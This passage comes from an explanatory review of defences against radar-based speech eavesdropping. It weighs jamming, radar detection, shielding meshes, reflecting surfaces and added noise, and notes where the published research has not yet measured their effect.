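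A jammer has to transmit in the same frequency band as the eavesdropper's radar, so the defender would first have to find that band with a spectrum analyser. The jammer would then have to keep transmitting, which could interfere with legitimate sensors such as car radars.

Jamming may also be illegal. Chang and colleagues write that it is "generally prohibited in non-military applications", citing the US Federal Communications Commission. The rules vary by country, but a company shouldn't assume it is allowed to jam radio signals to protect its own meeting room.

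Detecting the radar wouldn't cause interference. In *Who Speaks What from Afar*, Wang and colleagues call their attack "fully passive and undetectable". It leaves nothing in the room to find, but a radar has to transmit, so the attack can't be fully passive. Suitable equipment could in principle pick up the signal. The survey by Han and colleagues describes two systems that detect hidden eavesdroppers, one from up to 5 metres away and the other from up to 25. Both look for devices that intercept wireless data, so their ranges don't show how well a detector would find a radar aimed at a chip bag.

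Other suggested defences have not yet been measured. *mmWave-Whisper* proposes shielding phone earpieces to reduce detectable vibration. In the mmSpeech paper, Han and colleagues suggest damping vibrations, keeping loudspeakers away from surfaces that vibrate easily and adding unnoticeable noise below 4 kHz. Adding noise looks doubtful if it means ordinary random noise, because such noise raised WER only from 8.5% to 12.8% in the *EveGuard* tests.

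*Invisible Walls* (2026) describes a low-cost reflecting surface that disguises the information wireless signals carry about people and surroundings, while authorised receivers can still use that information. The surface is meant to prevent wireless sensing in general, and the paper isn't evidence that it protects against speech eavesdropping. Chang and colleagues note that such surfaces protect only a small area and may have to be close to the attacker's radar, about 1.2 metres away in one design, which is hard to arrange if nobody knows where the radar is.

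### Protecting a person who is speaking

MiSINFO and EveGuard protect only sound that a device plays. On a phone call, they hide the remote caller's voice only if the person listening has the protection, and they don't hide what that person says aloud.

A mesh blocks the radio signal, so it should help whether the radar measures a throat, a paper bag or a loudspeaker. Jamming could also help in all three cases where it is legal. However, the mesh test used a loudspeaker, so the mesh's effect on live speech has not been measured. Wavesdropper, which measures the throat, would be a good attack to use for that test.

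Chang and colleagues suggest that a device could play interfering sounds whenever it detects someone talking, but they leave this for future work. The added sound might hide speech from a radar that measures objects in the room, because it would shake the same objects. It would probably do little against a radar that measures the throat, since loud music didn't stop Wavesdropper.

They also argue that eavesdropping on live speech is unlikely in practice, citing Walker and Saxena's review. That argument is weaker for digits and keywords, so someone reading out a card number in a meeting room still has reason to want protection.
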